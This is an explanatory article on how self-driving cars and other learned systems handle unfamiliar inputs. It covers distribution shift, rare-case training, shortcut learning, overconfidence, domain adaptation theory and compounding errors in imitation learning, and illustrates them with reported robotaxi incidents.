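# Out-of-distribution generalisation and anomaly handling in self-driving cars and other deployed learned systems

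## Learned driving systems and the kinds of unfamiliar input they meet

A learned system is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from examples rather than from rules written by an engineer. Its makers collect data, such as camera images with the objects in them marked, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside a model until the model's outputs match the examples. Driverless taxis, delivery drones and programs that look for tumours in medical scans all contain such models. In use, they meet situations that were rare or absent in the data. Out-of-distribution generalisation is a model's ability to give correct outputs in these situations. Anomaly handling is what the wider system does when the model may be wrong, such as raising an alarm, slowing down, stopping or passing the problem to a person.

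Self-driving cars are the best-documented case because they fail in public and police, fire departments and regulators record the failures. They are also already in use outside the laboratory. *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), published by Alphabet's robotaxi company Waymo, reports that its cars have covered more than 200 million miles with no human driving.

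### One scene, two designs

Suppose a fire crew has run a hose across two lanes of a city street. A firefighter stands beside the hose and waves cars around it through the oncoming lane.

Classical driving systems are modular, with separate components that run in sequence. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes the usual order. A perception module detects and classifies objects, marks the drivable area and estimates where everything is and how fast it is moving. A prediction module forecasts the paths of other road users over the next several seconds. The planner then chooses a safe and comfortable path for the car, and a control layer turns that path into steering, throttle and braking.

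At the fire, perception might output a stationary box labelled "truck" and an upright box labelled "pedestrian". If the list of object classes does not include hoses, perception reports the hose as an unnamed obstacle or treats it as part of the road surface. Prediction forecasts that the pedestrian will keep standing still. The planner then has a person in its lane and a centre line it may not normally cross, so the car waits. If perception missed the hose and the firefighter moves aside, the car may instead drive over the hose. In both cases, perception does not pass on the firefighter's gesture, because a box and a label cannot represent it. Kapse (2026), in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, points out more generally that such outputs omit scene context that later modules could use, and that early mistakes affect later modules, as when a misread traffic light leads to a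 badly chosen path. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, attribute the weakness to the interfaces between modules. Engineers tune perception to score well on detection, but detection scores are only weakly related to good planning.

A similar scene took place in San Francisco on 9 February 2023, after an explosion and fire in a garage. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, obtained police camera footage of a driverless Waymo inching towards a hose that the fire department had just filled with water. An officer shouted at the car to stay, and put a burning flare in front of it, but it kept rolling until the police managed to shift it into park. The footage does not show which component was at fault.

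An end-to-end design replaces the chain with a single learned mapping from sensor data to a path or to steering commands. An early example is ALVINN, a 1989 research vehicle that Kapse describes. It fed a camera image of 30 by 32 points and a coarser laser range image through 29 internal units to 46 output units, which indicated how sharply to turn. Such a system has no separate component that interprets the firefighter's gesture. Training can link the arm movement to the path if the recordings include enough drivers obeying waving firefighters. If there are only a handful of examples, nothing else in the design supplies the rule, and an engineer who investigates the failure has no intermediate "pedestrian" output to inspect.

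Few current systems are as simple as ALVINN. Guan and colleagues observe that many models now sold or published as end-to-end keep internal maps, object lists and safety filters, and count as end-to-end because their makers train all of these parts together to produce the final driving plan. According to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are developing end-to-end networks, while a Waymo vice president says that pure versions did not meet the company's safety bar. Waymo has a long lead in driverless operation to defend, and its own design falls between pure end-to-end and fully modular systems. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes components that exchange learned numerical summaries and train as one system, but also output explicit objects and road layouts, which a separate layer uses to check each proposed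 path. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* treats the popular contrast between the two companies as exaggerated. All of these systems depend on what their training data contained. When an input is unfamiliar, the choice of design mostly determines where information is lost and how easily an engineer can find the loss afterwards.

### What "distribution" means

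A learned driving system takes an input x, such as a camera image, for which there is a correct output y, such as the objects in the image or the right path. The training distribution p(x, y) describes how probable each pairing of input and correct output is in the mix of situations from which the training examples came. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) explains that standard machine learning assumes that the data a model meets in use come from the same distribution as its training data, and that each example is independent of the last.

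Laboratory tests satisfy the assumption that test data resemble training data, because engineers shuffle their recordings and set some aside for testing. A high score therefore shows that the model handles data like those it trained on. On the road, the assumption fails in small ways even in ordinary driving. Sinha and colleagues point out that a perception model trains on a shuffled mixture of weather from many trips, while a car on one trip usually meets one kind of weather. If the model performs poorly in fog, its errors come one after another on a foggy trip instead of being scattered among thousands of good predictions.

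A distribution shift is a difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it meets in use. The joint probability p(x, y) of an input x and its label y can be factored as either p(x) · p(y | x) or p(y) · p(x | y), where the bar means "given". The standard types of shift differ in which of these factors changes.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes, but the right answer for any given input, described by p(y | x), stays the same. A car trained on daytime images meets covariate shift when it drives at night, since a pedestrian in the dark is still a pedestrian. So does a tumour detector when the hospital buys a scanner with different contrast. The model can still fail, because training constrained its outputs only for inputs similar to the training examples.

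Label shift occurs when the proportions of the classes, p(y), change but the appearance of each class, p(x | y), stays the same. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian detector moved to a country with more pedestrians. In medical imaging, label shift can drastically change how often a detector's flags are correct. A hypothetical detector might flag 90% of scans with cancer and wrongly flag 10% of healthy ones. In a specialist clinic where half the patients have cancer, 90% of its flags would be correct. In a screening programme where 1% of people have cancer, only about 8% would be correct, even though its error rates are the same.

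Concept shift changes p(y | x), so that the same input now calls for a different output. California lets drivers turn right at a red light after stopping unless a sign forbids it, while New York City forbids the turn unless a sign allows it, so near-identical images of junctions in the two places can have different correct actions. In radiology, new guidance could count a small lung nodule as benign when it used to require a follow-up scan. Training on more of the old data makes the model worse under the new rule, because it reinforces the old answer. Concepts can also drift slowly. Sinha and colleagues mention a drone whose motors wear out, so that the same command produces less and less of the expected motion.

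The boundaries between these types depend on what one counts as part of x. Suppose a police officer in a junction holds up a hand to stop traffic while the light is green. If the officer is in the picture, the scene is an uncommon input with its own correct answer. But if a passing van hides the officer, the picture is identical to thousands of ordinary green lights, even though the correct answer is now "stop". Sinha and colleagues list this kind of change, in something important that the model does not observe, as a cause of sudden concept shift.

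### Rare, absent, or oddly combined

People use "the car had never seen this before" for three situations that call for different remedies.

A situation may be rare but present in the training data. An overturned lorry, for example, might appear in a few clips out of many millions. The model may handle one badly because it had too few examples to learn from, even though the distribution has not shifted and lorries overturn about as often as the data implied. Adding more examples, or giving the existing ones more weight in training, addresses the problem directly. Together, the many rare situations of this kind form the long tail, which a large fleet meets regularly.

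Other inputs are missing from the training data altogether. Sinha and colleagues describe a test in which a bird detector is trained only on land birds and then shown waterbirds. An incident one night in March 2023 might be a road equivalent. According to fire department reports published by Mission Local, two driverless Cruise cars drove through warning tape into overhead transit wires that a windstorm had brought down, and kept going until the wires on their roofs pulled tight. A fleet could collect data for years without recording such an event. Its engineers cannot give extra weight to examples they do not have, so they must rely on broader training or on an alarm for unfamiliar inputs.

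A semantic anomaly is an unfamiliar combination of familiar things. A common example is a truck carrying traffic lights to a building site. The detector correctly identifies the traffic lights, but the car should not obey them. A more serious example is the rolling roadblock, which California's highway police use to clear debris or protect an accident scene. A patrol car switches on its lights and weaves slowly across all the lanes, holding back the traffic behind it. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, reports that a Waymo caught behind one in 2026 tried to drive past. Police cars, flashing lights and lane changes are all common on the road, but it is their combination here that means nobody may pass. Waymo's own example is a burning vehicle beside lanes that are physically clear, where the right response is to turn round or take another route. The company uses a model with general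 knowledge from images and text to provide that kind of judgement.

Research terms don't match these distinctions neatly. *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) defines the task as spotting inputs that belong to none of the training categories, and reserves "anomaly detection" largely for things that look wrong. Neither definition would cover a rolling roadblock. Waymo and NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, also disagree about what is unfamiliar. In a 2026 account, Waymo lists a police officer's hand signals at a collision among situations far outside its standard training data, while NHTSA rejects the industry's term "edge case" for emergency scenes.

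### The operational design domain

Regulators approve an automated vehicle's operational design domain, which is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which it may drive, rather than its training distribution, which nobody can write down in full. Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026), filed in California, lists the road types and maps the permitted areas for the company's two vehicle models. The state's motor vehicle department last approved this version in November 2025. The domain can also shrink. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the same department barred Waymo from the state's freeways in November 2026, after robotaxis entered active construction zones. The company then stopped freeway driving across the country.

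The domain excludes some situations the model can handle and includes others it cannot. A dry freeway at noon is now outside Waymo's domain, although its cars have driven on many like it. The firefighter with the hose is inside the domain, because the scene takes place on an approved street, in good weather, at a legal speed. A domain defined by road class and rainfall excludes whole families of covariate shift, such as snow, but it does very little against semantic anomalies, because no list of permitted conditions can cover every meaning a scene might have.

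### When an unfamiliar input matters

The definitions so far compare an input with a dataset. Sinha and colleagues argue that this comparison is not enough for a machine that acts. In addition to distribution shift, which concerns averages over many inputs, they define functional uncertainty as how far one can trust a particular model on a particular input. They propose judging this by a standard based on the whole machine's task. For a delivery drone, the standard could be the quality of the landing rather than a general measure of the gap between the predicted and true labels.

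The most statistically unusual input is not always the most dangerous. For example, a drone's vision model might fail to detect both a distant bird, of a breed missing from the training data, and a nearby tree. A purely statistical test might rank the bird as more unusual, but only the tree is likely to make the drone crash. The danger also depends on speed, since missing an obstacle in a single image may be harmless in slow flight but can make avoidance impossible in fast flight.

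On a street, too, an input can look unfamiliar without being dangerous. Someone in an inflatable dinosaur costume on the far pavement resembles nothing in a normal dataset, and a classifier may mislabel them, but this does no harm because the planner needs only their position and motion. An ordinary-looking scene can still be dangerous, as it was in May 2026 at a junction where officers were directing traffic by hand. According to the account of Waymo's recall filing in AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a robotaxi stopped at an officer's signal. Cross-traffic then blocked its view of the officer, the junction looked clear, and the car rolled forward into a collision. The Straits Times confirms the collision and the hidden officer. Clear junctions are common in driving datasets, but this one was dangerous because of what had happened a few seconds earlier.

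Sinha and colleagues offer a research agenda based on hypothetical machines, without experiments. One difficulty with their proposal is that the drone must correctly estimate that the bird is far away before dismissing it as irrelevant, and it may have to use the same perception model that is in doubt. They suggest using evidence from outside the model, such as other sensors, or a second grasp computed by older methods to check the one a robot arm's learned policy proposes. An end-to-end system has fewer places to add such checks, because it may output only a path, without separately identifying objects such as a bird or a tree. A check on the finished path, like Waymo's validation layer, still works there, but it will pass a physically possible path across a fire hose unless something has marked the hose as an obstacle.

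A driving system can detect a hazard correctly and still respond unsafely. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a defect in which a Waymo on a faster road "may slow but not stop" after detecting a flooded lane that it may be unable to cross. A test of the perception model alone would not reveal this defect, because the vehicle does detect the flooding.

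## Why training for average accuracy leaves rare cases badly handled

Engineers train most models by empirical risk minimisation. The risk of a model f is its expected loss over the training distribution, R(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], where the loss ℓ is a penalty for the gap between the model's output f(x) and the correct output y. Nobody knows the full distribution, so training minimises the average loss over the collected examples instead. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) point out in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that the usual test on held-back data also measures only aggregate performance. A good result is very weak evidence about any situation that the held-back data barely contain.

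Splitting the average shows why. If a rare situation makes up a share p of all inputs, then

R(f) = (1 − p) · R_common(f) + p · R_rare(f)

and performance on the rare situation, however bad, counts only in proportion to p. Suppose that a fire hose lies across the road in one input out of 10,000, and that training has to choose between two models.

| | Errors on common inputs | Errors on rare inputs | Average error |
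|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1.00% | 100% | 1.010% |
| Model B | 1.02% | 10% | 1.021% |

Model A's average error rate is 0.9999 × 1.00% + 0.0001 × 100% ≈ 1.010%, and Model B's is 0.9999 × 1.02% + 0.0001 × 10% ≈ 1.021%. Training therefore selects Model A, which fails at every hose. Over a million inputs, Model B would make about 200 more mistakes on common inputs and 90 fewer on rare ones. If the common mistakes are slightly late lane changes and the rare ones are drives across a hose full of water, Model B is the better driver, but the average counts every mistake equally. Engineers could reverse the choice by counting each rare mistake as more than about 2.2 common ones. Group-robust training methods, which a later section explains, build on this idea.

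A test on 10,000 held-back inputs would not expose the problem. It would contain about one hose, and on average Model A would make 101 mistakes and Model B 102. That difference is far smaller than the chance variation, which is about ten.

The example assumes a trade-off between common and rare inputs. A large network may be able to get both right, in which case failing at the hose no longer improves average accuracy. But training still has to find such a network, with very few rare cases in the data to guide the search.

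### Too few examples to learn from

At each small step of training, the algorithm takes a batch of examples and computes the gradient, the direction in which to adjust each of the network's numbers to reduce the average loss on that batch. With batches of 512 examples, a situation that occurs once in 10,000 inputs appears in about one batch in twenty. One that occurs once in a million inputs appears in about one batch in 2,000, and the steps in between may undo some of what the network learned from it.

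Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, express this difficulty mathematically. They divide driving data into a small share ρ of safety-critical events and a remainder that, on average, contributes nothing to learning about safety but still adds random noise to the gradient. Under a simplifying assumption about the size of that noise, the variance of the ordinary gradient estimate is at least 1/ρ times that of an estimate that sets the remainder's contributions to zero. If one event in a million is critical, the variance is at least a million times as large. Liu and Feng conclude that a network may learn little about rare events even from a dataset that contains plenty of them. Their division is too clean, because ordinary driving also teaches a network what pedestrians look like and how cars brake, which helps in an emergency, but ordinary driving does still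 add noise to the gradient.

Liu and Feng propose training only on the critical events, which would reduce the noise, but someone must first decide which events are critical. They argue that crashes alone are not enough, because the network must also learn from near misses in which the car did the right thing. Much of the recording of any crash also shows uneventful driving.

Finding the examples is also hard work. For *SearchAD*, Embacher, Uhrig and colleagues (2026) took 423,798 images from eleven existing driving datasets and had people search every one for 90 rare kinds of object and scene, including firefighters, wheelchairs and temporarily invalid road markings, which took eight months. Each of the 30 rarest classes appears in fewer than 250 of the 344,966 training and validation images, and some appear in fewer than 50. Only one of the eleven datasets, a collection of traffic-sign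 images, contains all 90 classes. KITTI, a long-established driving benchmark, contains 47, so an engineer who used it alone would have no examples of the other 43.

Software does not yet replace this manual search. Embacher and colleagues tested models that rank images by how well they match a written description. The best reached a mean average precision of 14.27%, where 100% means every relevant image ranks above every irrelevant one. Searches for cows returned traffic signs with cows on them, and searches for fog returned dirty windscreens. In a search for firefighters, three models ranked a picture of a fire crew first, while a fourth scored 3.33%, equivalent to ranking a single correct picture thirtieth. For one model, precision fell from 13.51% on the largest third of objects to 1.45% on the smallest third. Small objects include the debris and animals that a car most needs to detect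 early.

*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a search through 6,391,012 miles of Waymo driving logs for difficult scenes, such as construction zones, animals on the road and vehicles cutting in. Automatic filters kept 6,888 miles, about 0.1% of the total. Human reviewers then kept about 30% of that, or 0.03% of the original miles. The filters relied partly on labels from Waymo's own detection and tracking software, so they could overlook objects that the software had missed.

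### Shortcuts

Even with enough examples, a network may learn the wrong rule. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) demonstrate this in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* with a toy problem, in which they trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network scored well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers moved the stars and moons to other positions, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned to classify them by position rather than shape.

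At least three rules classify the training pictures perfectly: one uses shape, another uses position, and a third uses the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Nothing in the data favours shape, although people assume it is the intended rule. Geirhos and colleagues call a rule a shortcut if it works on held-back data from the same source as the training data but fails on data that differ systematically from it. Empirical risk minimisation does not penalise a shortcut, because its average loss is just as low as the intended rule's.

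Shortcuts turn up in real systems as well. Image classifiers have failed to recognise cows on beaches because the cows in their training pictures mostly stood on grass. A pneumonia detector did well on X-rays from the hospitals in its training data but badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned little about the disease itself and relied largely on identifying the hospital, for instance from a metal token that staff placed in the image, and on how common pneumonia was there.

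A driving model could learn to recognise firefighters by the red engine behind them. If most recordings of firefighters included the engine, the model would pass its tests but fail when a firefighter stood around the corner from it. The model would have been using the wrong cue in the common scenes too, even though the failure would look like bad luck with a rare one.

Collecting more of the same data does little against this kind of shortcut, because the engine is behind the firefighter in the new recordings too. Geirhos and colleagues observe that datasets larger by orders of magnitude still contain shortcuts, and conclude that data cannot replace assumptions. For example, their network for the stars and moons was fully connected, so each position in the picture had its own adjustable numbers. A convolutional network applies the same small pattern detectors everywhere in the picture. This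 design builds in the assumption that position does not matter, so such a network could not have learned the position rule.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

D'Amour and colleagues found that networks with the same design and training data often fail in different ways, so shortcuts in the data are not the whole explanation. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in the random seed, which sets details such as the network's starting numbers. Their accuracy on ordinary test photographs was nearly identical, with a mean of 75.9% and a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, mean accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points.

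The researchers attribute this spread to underspecification, meaning that the training data and the test together don't determine which of many models that score equally well training will produce. These models agree on familiar inputs but differ on unfamiliar ones. Ordinary test accuracy was at most weakly related to accuracy on the corrupted photographs, so an engineer who kept the copy with the best test score would be choosing almost at random with respect to accuracy on pixelated images.

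In a more practical case, D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a model that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, again changing only the random starting point of the last stage of training. Accuracy varied more between copies on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. In one pair of copies, the predicted probabilities matched the true rates of disease about equally well on the four familiar camera types, but on the new camera the match was closer for one copy than for the other. A hospital with the new camera would therefore have got a better or worse product depending on the random starting point. The test on that camera used only 287 images, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but a statistical test suggested it was unlikely to be due to chance.

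A company that retrains its driving model every few weeks faces the same risk. Two successive versions could score equally on the standard test but respond differently to a firefighter's wave, and nobody would know unless the company tested for firefighters specifically. D'Amour and colleagues recommend that engineers write down the behaviour they require and test for it directly. They also report that behaviour on unfamiliar inputs can improve without reducing average accuracy. The trade-off between Model A and Model B can cause failures on rare cases, but a model can also fail on them without it.

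### High confidence far from the data

Low confidence scores on unfamiliar inputs would at least warn the rest of the system that the model might be wrong, but standard networks do not reliably produce them. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) prove that ReLU networks, a very common type, give high confidence scores to inputs extremely far from the training data.

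A ReLU network's confidence in its classification approaches 100% as the input moves away from everything in the training data. Each unit in such a network outputs its input when it is positive and zero otherwise, so the network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, within which every output is a straight-line function of the input. If an input x is multiplied by a growing number α, the point αx eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From there on, each class score changes at a constant rate, so the gap between the highest score and the others grows without limit. The softmax function converts these scores into confidence by dividing exp(f_k), where f_k is the score for class k, by the sum of exp(f_r) over all classes r. With two classes, a gap of 2 gives 88% confidence and a gap of 10 gives 99.995%.

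The theorem needs only a mild condition on the network, but Hein and colleagues say that it does not directly apply to images, whose pixel values have a minimum and a maximum and so cannot be scaled up without end. For a car's camera inputs, the evidence of overconfidence comes from experiments in which networks have assigned high confidence to noise and to pictures of unrelated things. The theorem is still a reason to expect such results. Softmax confidence compares the known classes with one another, and the training loss is an average over the training examples, so the loss places no direct constraint on the scores for other inputs.

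A network's overconfidence far from its training data comes from its design, which designers can change. Hein and colleagues prove that radial basis function networks, an older type that scores inputs by their closeness to stored examples, give nearly equal confidence to every class far from the data. They also reduced overconfidence in ordinary networks by training them to be unsure about noise images. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra output class and proves that this stops confidence in the original classes from growing arbitrarily high. In ReLU networks, the extra class dominates far from the data. These guarantees cover inputs far from the training data, but the image of a semantic anomaly such as the rolling roadblock may lie close to thousands of training images.

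### What theory can promise

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, give a formula for how far good performance can carry over to new conditions. It concerns classifiers with two possible answers, trained on a source distribution S, such as daytime driving, and used on a target distribution T, such as driving at night. For every classifier h in the set H from which training can choose,

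ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

plus a term for sampling error that shrinks as the samples grow.

On the left, ε_T(h) is the error rate on the target, which engineers want to know. Ordinary training reduces ε_S(h), the error rate on the source.

The divergence d(S, T) measures the difference between the two distributions by how often classifiers in H disagree on each. Half of d is the largest gap, over all pairs of classifiers in H, between how often the pair disagrees by day and how often it disagrees at night. If two classifiers give the same answers by day and different answers at night, engineers cannot tell from daytime data which one to trust at night. D'Amour and colleagues observed this problem with their fifth camera. Engineers can estimate the divergence without knowing any correct answers for the target by training another classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. The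 more easily it succeeds, the larger the divergence.

The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error that any single classifier in H can achieve on the two distributions. It is small when one rule suits both, and concept shift makes it large. For example, a rule for right turns at a red light that is based only on the junction will often be wrong in either California or New York City. Measuring λ requires correct answers from the target. *Domain Adversarial Neural Networks for Domain Generalization* (2021) warns against ignoring λ and notes that methods which alter the data to reduce the divergence also change λ.

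If the source error is 1%, half the divergence is 5% and λ is 2%, the target error is at most 8%. But if the target consists only of fire scenes, and the models in H can easily tell those from ordinary driving, half the divergence approaches 100% and the upper limit on the target error reaches 100%. The model might still handle the fire well, but its low error on ordinary driving doesn't guarantee that.

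A better formula would not close this gap. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) proves that no method using labelled source data and unlabelled target data can guarantee success unless the two input distributions are similar and some classifier does well on both source and target. This holds even when the correct answer for each input stays the same. The paper also shows that a popular technique, giving more weight to source examples that resemble the target, can greatly improve the result on one task and badly damage it on another, even when the two tasks look identical in the available data.

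A learning method needs assumptions to handle situations missing from its training data. Suppose two cities have identical driving records, in which no vehicle ever carries a flashing purple light. Such a light then appears in both cities, meaning stop in one and keep moving in the other. A learning method cannot tell the cities apart from these records, so whatever response it favours will be wrong in one of them. An engineer can add an assumption from outside the data, for example that any unfamiliar flashing light calls for caution. How well the model generalises will then depend on how well that assumption fits the world.

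### Whether more data solves it

Even a large fleet can take years to record many examples of a rare event. If an event occurs once in a million miles, collecting 1,000 examples takes a billion miles on average. Waymo's 200 million driverless miles would contain about 200 examples, and a fleet that drove five million miles a week would need almost four years to collect 1,000.

The reply is partly right, because those billion miles would supply about 1,000 examples of every other event with the same frequency. But they would supply only about ten examples of an event that occurs once in 100 million miles, which is roughly how often human drivers have a fatal crash, according to the figures Liu and Feng use. A larger dataset with the same mix would contain more rare examples but leave p unchanged, so their weight in the average would not increase. With a hundred times as much data, Model A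 would still average 1.010% and Model B 1.021%.

Scale has clearly improved driving models. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a series of Waymo models on up to 447,000 hours of human driving, covering 5.6 million miles. As they increased computing power, model size and data together, the training loss and the number of failures in 30-second simulations both fell predictably. A failure meant causing a collision or making much more or much less progress than the human driver. The failures followed a curve that levels off above zero. The researchers do not know whether that floor reflects real unpredictability on the road, and they suspect it is caused by the limited dataset and the simplified scene descriptions given to the models. The dataset would contain only five or six examples of a once-in-a-million-miles event, so the measured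 improvement is weak evidence of how well the models handle such events.

Each further gain from simply adding data also requires more data than the last. *DriveVLA-W0* (2025) summarises a study by Naumann and colleagues in which driving scores rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of data, so each doubling brought about the same gain. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) found steady improvement with data for most types of manoeuvre but erratic results for reversing, because so few cases occurred. Collisions while reversing disappeared once the training set passed 5,000 scenes, which is encouraging, but a handful of cases cannot establish a low collision rate.

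Changing the mix of training data looks more promising than adding more of it. Baniodeh and colleagues say that modes such as driving straight dominate their training data, and suggest this is one reason driving models need so much. They cite a 2024 study by Zheng and colleagues, using 30,000 hours of driving, that reported significant gains from a larger share of long-tail scenarios. By 2026, researchers were also generating the missing scenes. *OpenLongTail* (2026) synthesises multi-camera recordings of events such as work zones and encounters with uncommon vehicles. *FPD-Drive* (2026), which says common driving patterns still dominate the available data, adds about 159,000 generated scenes to the original 240,000. Almost all of the new scenes are left and right turns, which the original data under-represented. The researchers specify the objects, their positions and their interactions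 by hand, so the generator can produce only the kinds of situation that someone has already thought of.

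## How small errors grow when a model acts on its own predictions

A car's steering changes what its camera records a moment later, whereas a model that labels photographs has no influence on the next photograph. A policy is a learned rule that maps what a system observes to what it does. Because a driving policy's actions affect its next inputs, they can take the car outside the policy's training distribution even on an ordinary street in good weather, with no unusual objects in view.

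Imitation learning trains a policy to copy recorded expert behaviour. Its simplest form, behaviour cloning, treats each recorded moment as a separate example, with the camera image as the input and the driver's action as the correct output. Good drivers stay near the middle of the lane, so their recordings contain few images taken half a metre to one side. If the cloned policy steers slightly too far left, the next image is a little less familiar, the next command is less reliable, and the car may drift further. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, point out that behaviour cloning makes the usual assumption that training and test data come from the same distribution, even though the policy influences its own test inputs.

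### From one mistake to the square of the horizon

The horizon T is the number of decisions in a trip. Suppose that each decision has a cost between 0 and 1, and that J is the expected total for the trip. Let ε be the average probability that the learned policy π chooses a different action from the expert π* in the situations that the expert meets. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the 2010 result as

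J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

Until its first mistake, the learned policy acts as the expert would and meets the same situations. The chance of a first mistake at a given step is therefore no higher than the error rate on expert data for that step. Adding these chances over the whole trip gives at most Tε. After a mistake, the expert data no longer show how well the policy performs, so the proof assumes the maximum cost of 1 at every remaining step. At most T steps remain, so mistakes add at most T × Tε = T²ε to the expected cost of the trip.

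Suppose a car makes ten decisions a second for 100 seconds, so T is 1,000, and ε is 0.0001. If each mistake adds a penalty of 1 and has no effect on later steps, the expected penalty is 1,000 × 0.0001 = 0.1. The worst-case bound is 1,000² × 0.0001 = 100. If errors are spread evenly over the trip and the car never recovers, the expected penalty is about 48. The bound is higher because mistakes might cluster at the start, when more of the trip remains to go wrong. Doubling the trip to 2,000 decisions doubles the expected penalty from isolated mistakes to 0.2 and quadruples the bound to 400.

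The extra cost cannot exceed 1 per step, or T over T steps, so *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the bound as the smaller of T and T²ε, up to a constant. At this error rate, T and T²ε are equal at 10,000 decisions, or about 17 minutes of driving.

Some tasks do behave this badly. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts a sequence one item at a time, using its previous prediction as input. An error makes the following predictions wrong too, until another error cancels it. Kääriäinen's formula gives about 47 expected mistakes for the numbers above.

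Driving is usually more forgiving, because a driver who has drifted 20 centimetres can steer back. Ross and colleagues prove a second bound, J(π*) + uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If recovery takes ten steps at full cost, u is 10 and the extra cost is at most 10 × 1,000 × 0.0001 = 1. If the wrong action puts the car on a railway crossing as a train arrives, later steering cannot undo the mistake, and u may be close to T. In this bound, ε is the error rate in the situations that the learned policy itself brings about, so a low error rate on recordings of good driving does not show that ε is low.

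### DAgger

To lower the error rate in those situations, Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It works as follows:

1. The expert drives, and engineers train a first policy on the recordings.
2. The learned policy drives. For each situation it reaches, the expert supplies the action they would have taken.
3. Engineers add these situations and the expert's answers to all the earlier data.
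4. They train a new policy on the whole collection and go back to step 2. After a chosen number of rounds, they keep the policy that performs best in validation.

If the first policy drifts half a metre to the left, the dataset gains images from that position labelled "steer right". The expert can also take control part of the time in the early rounds, for example for half of the second round and a quarter of the third, because a poor early policy would otherwise collect many situations that a better one never reaches.

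Ross and colleagues prove that, after a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, at least one of the policies has an extra cost of at most uTε plus a constant, where ε is the average error of the best single policy on all the situations collected. The proof requires the loss to be bowl-shaped with a single minimum, which is generally not the case for neural networks.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game whose track floats in space, so a steering error can send the kart over the edge. The policy steered five times a second from a 25 by 19 pixel image. Behaviour cloning did not improve with more laps of expert driving, because the laps were all alike and showed little about recovering from mistakes. After 15 rounds of DAgger, each adding one lap of about 1,000 examples, the kart never fell off.

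In a Super Mario game, a policy trained to copy an expert planning program often left Mario stuck against an obstacle. The expert always jumped from further back, so its recordings never showed how to get free. DAgger added these situations to the training data, and the policy learned to escape them. The best DAgger policy covered an average distance of 3,030 on stages about 4,200 to 4,300 long.

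DAgger is harder to use on a public road because step 2 puts an imperfect policy in control of a car. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes the expert's task as judging whether one agrees with the policy's action and, if not, what should have happened instead. This is awkward for steering and braking, because the expert can't feel the car respond to their corrections. Simulation avoids the danger, but DAgger still does little to prepare the policy for the fire hose, because it only corrects the shift caused by the policy's own actions. Events with outside causes stay as rare in the training data as before.

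### When the quadratic growth is avoidable

The T² bound is stated for a given error rate ε, but in practice ε depends on the amount of data, and longer trips provide more data. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021) notes that in Ross and Bagnell's worst-case example, a single expert recording is enough to learn the task perfectly.

Later theory makes the point general. Suppose that the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, that training chooses from a finite set Π of policies that includes the expert's, and that it picks the policy that makes n complete recorded trips most probable. With high probability, the extra cost is then at most a constant times

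R · log|Π| / n

where R is the most that one trip can cost and |Π| is the number of policies in the set. The horizon does not appear, so the cost does not grow with it under two conditions. R must not depend on the length of the trip, as when a crash counts as 1 whenever it happens. The set of policies must not become more complex on longer trips, which holds if one network makes every decision. If each step can add its own cost, R equals T and the growth is linear. In experiments in two simulated environments, one of them based on Atari games, the gap between the cloned policy and the expert stayed level or narrowed slightly as the horizon grew.

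The error bound is again quadratic in the number of steps per trip, T, when a policy has to learn the right action separately for each step and situation. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* gives a bound for behaviour cloning in this case that is proportional to |S|T²/N, where |S| is the number of possible situations and N the number of recorded trips. It also shows that consulting an expert during training, as DAgger does, cannot improve on this bound in the worst case. DAgger's advantage depends on the task allowing the policy to recover from mistakes.

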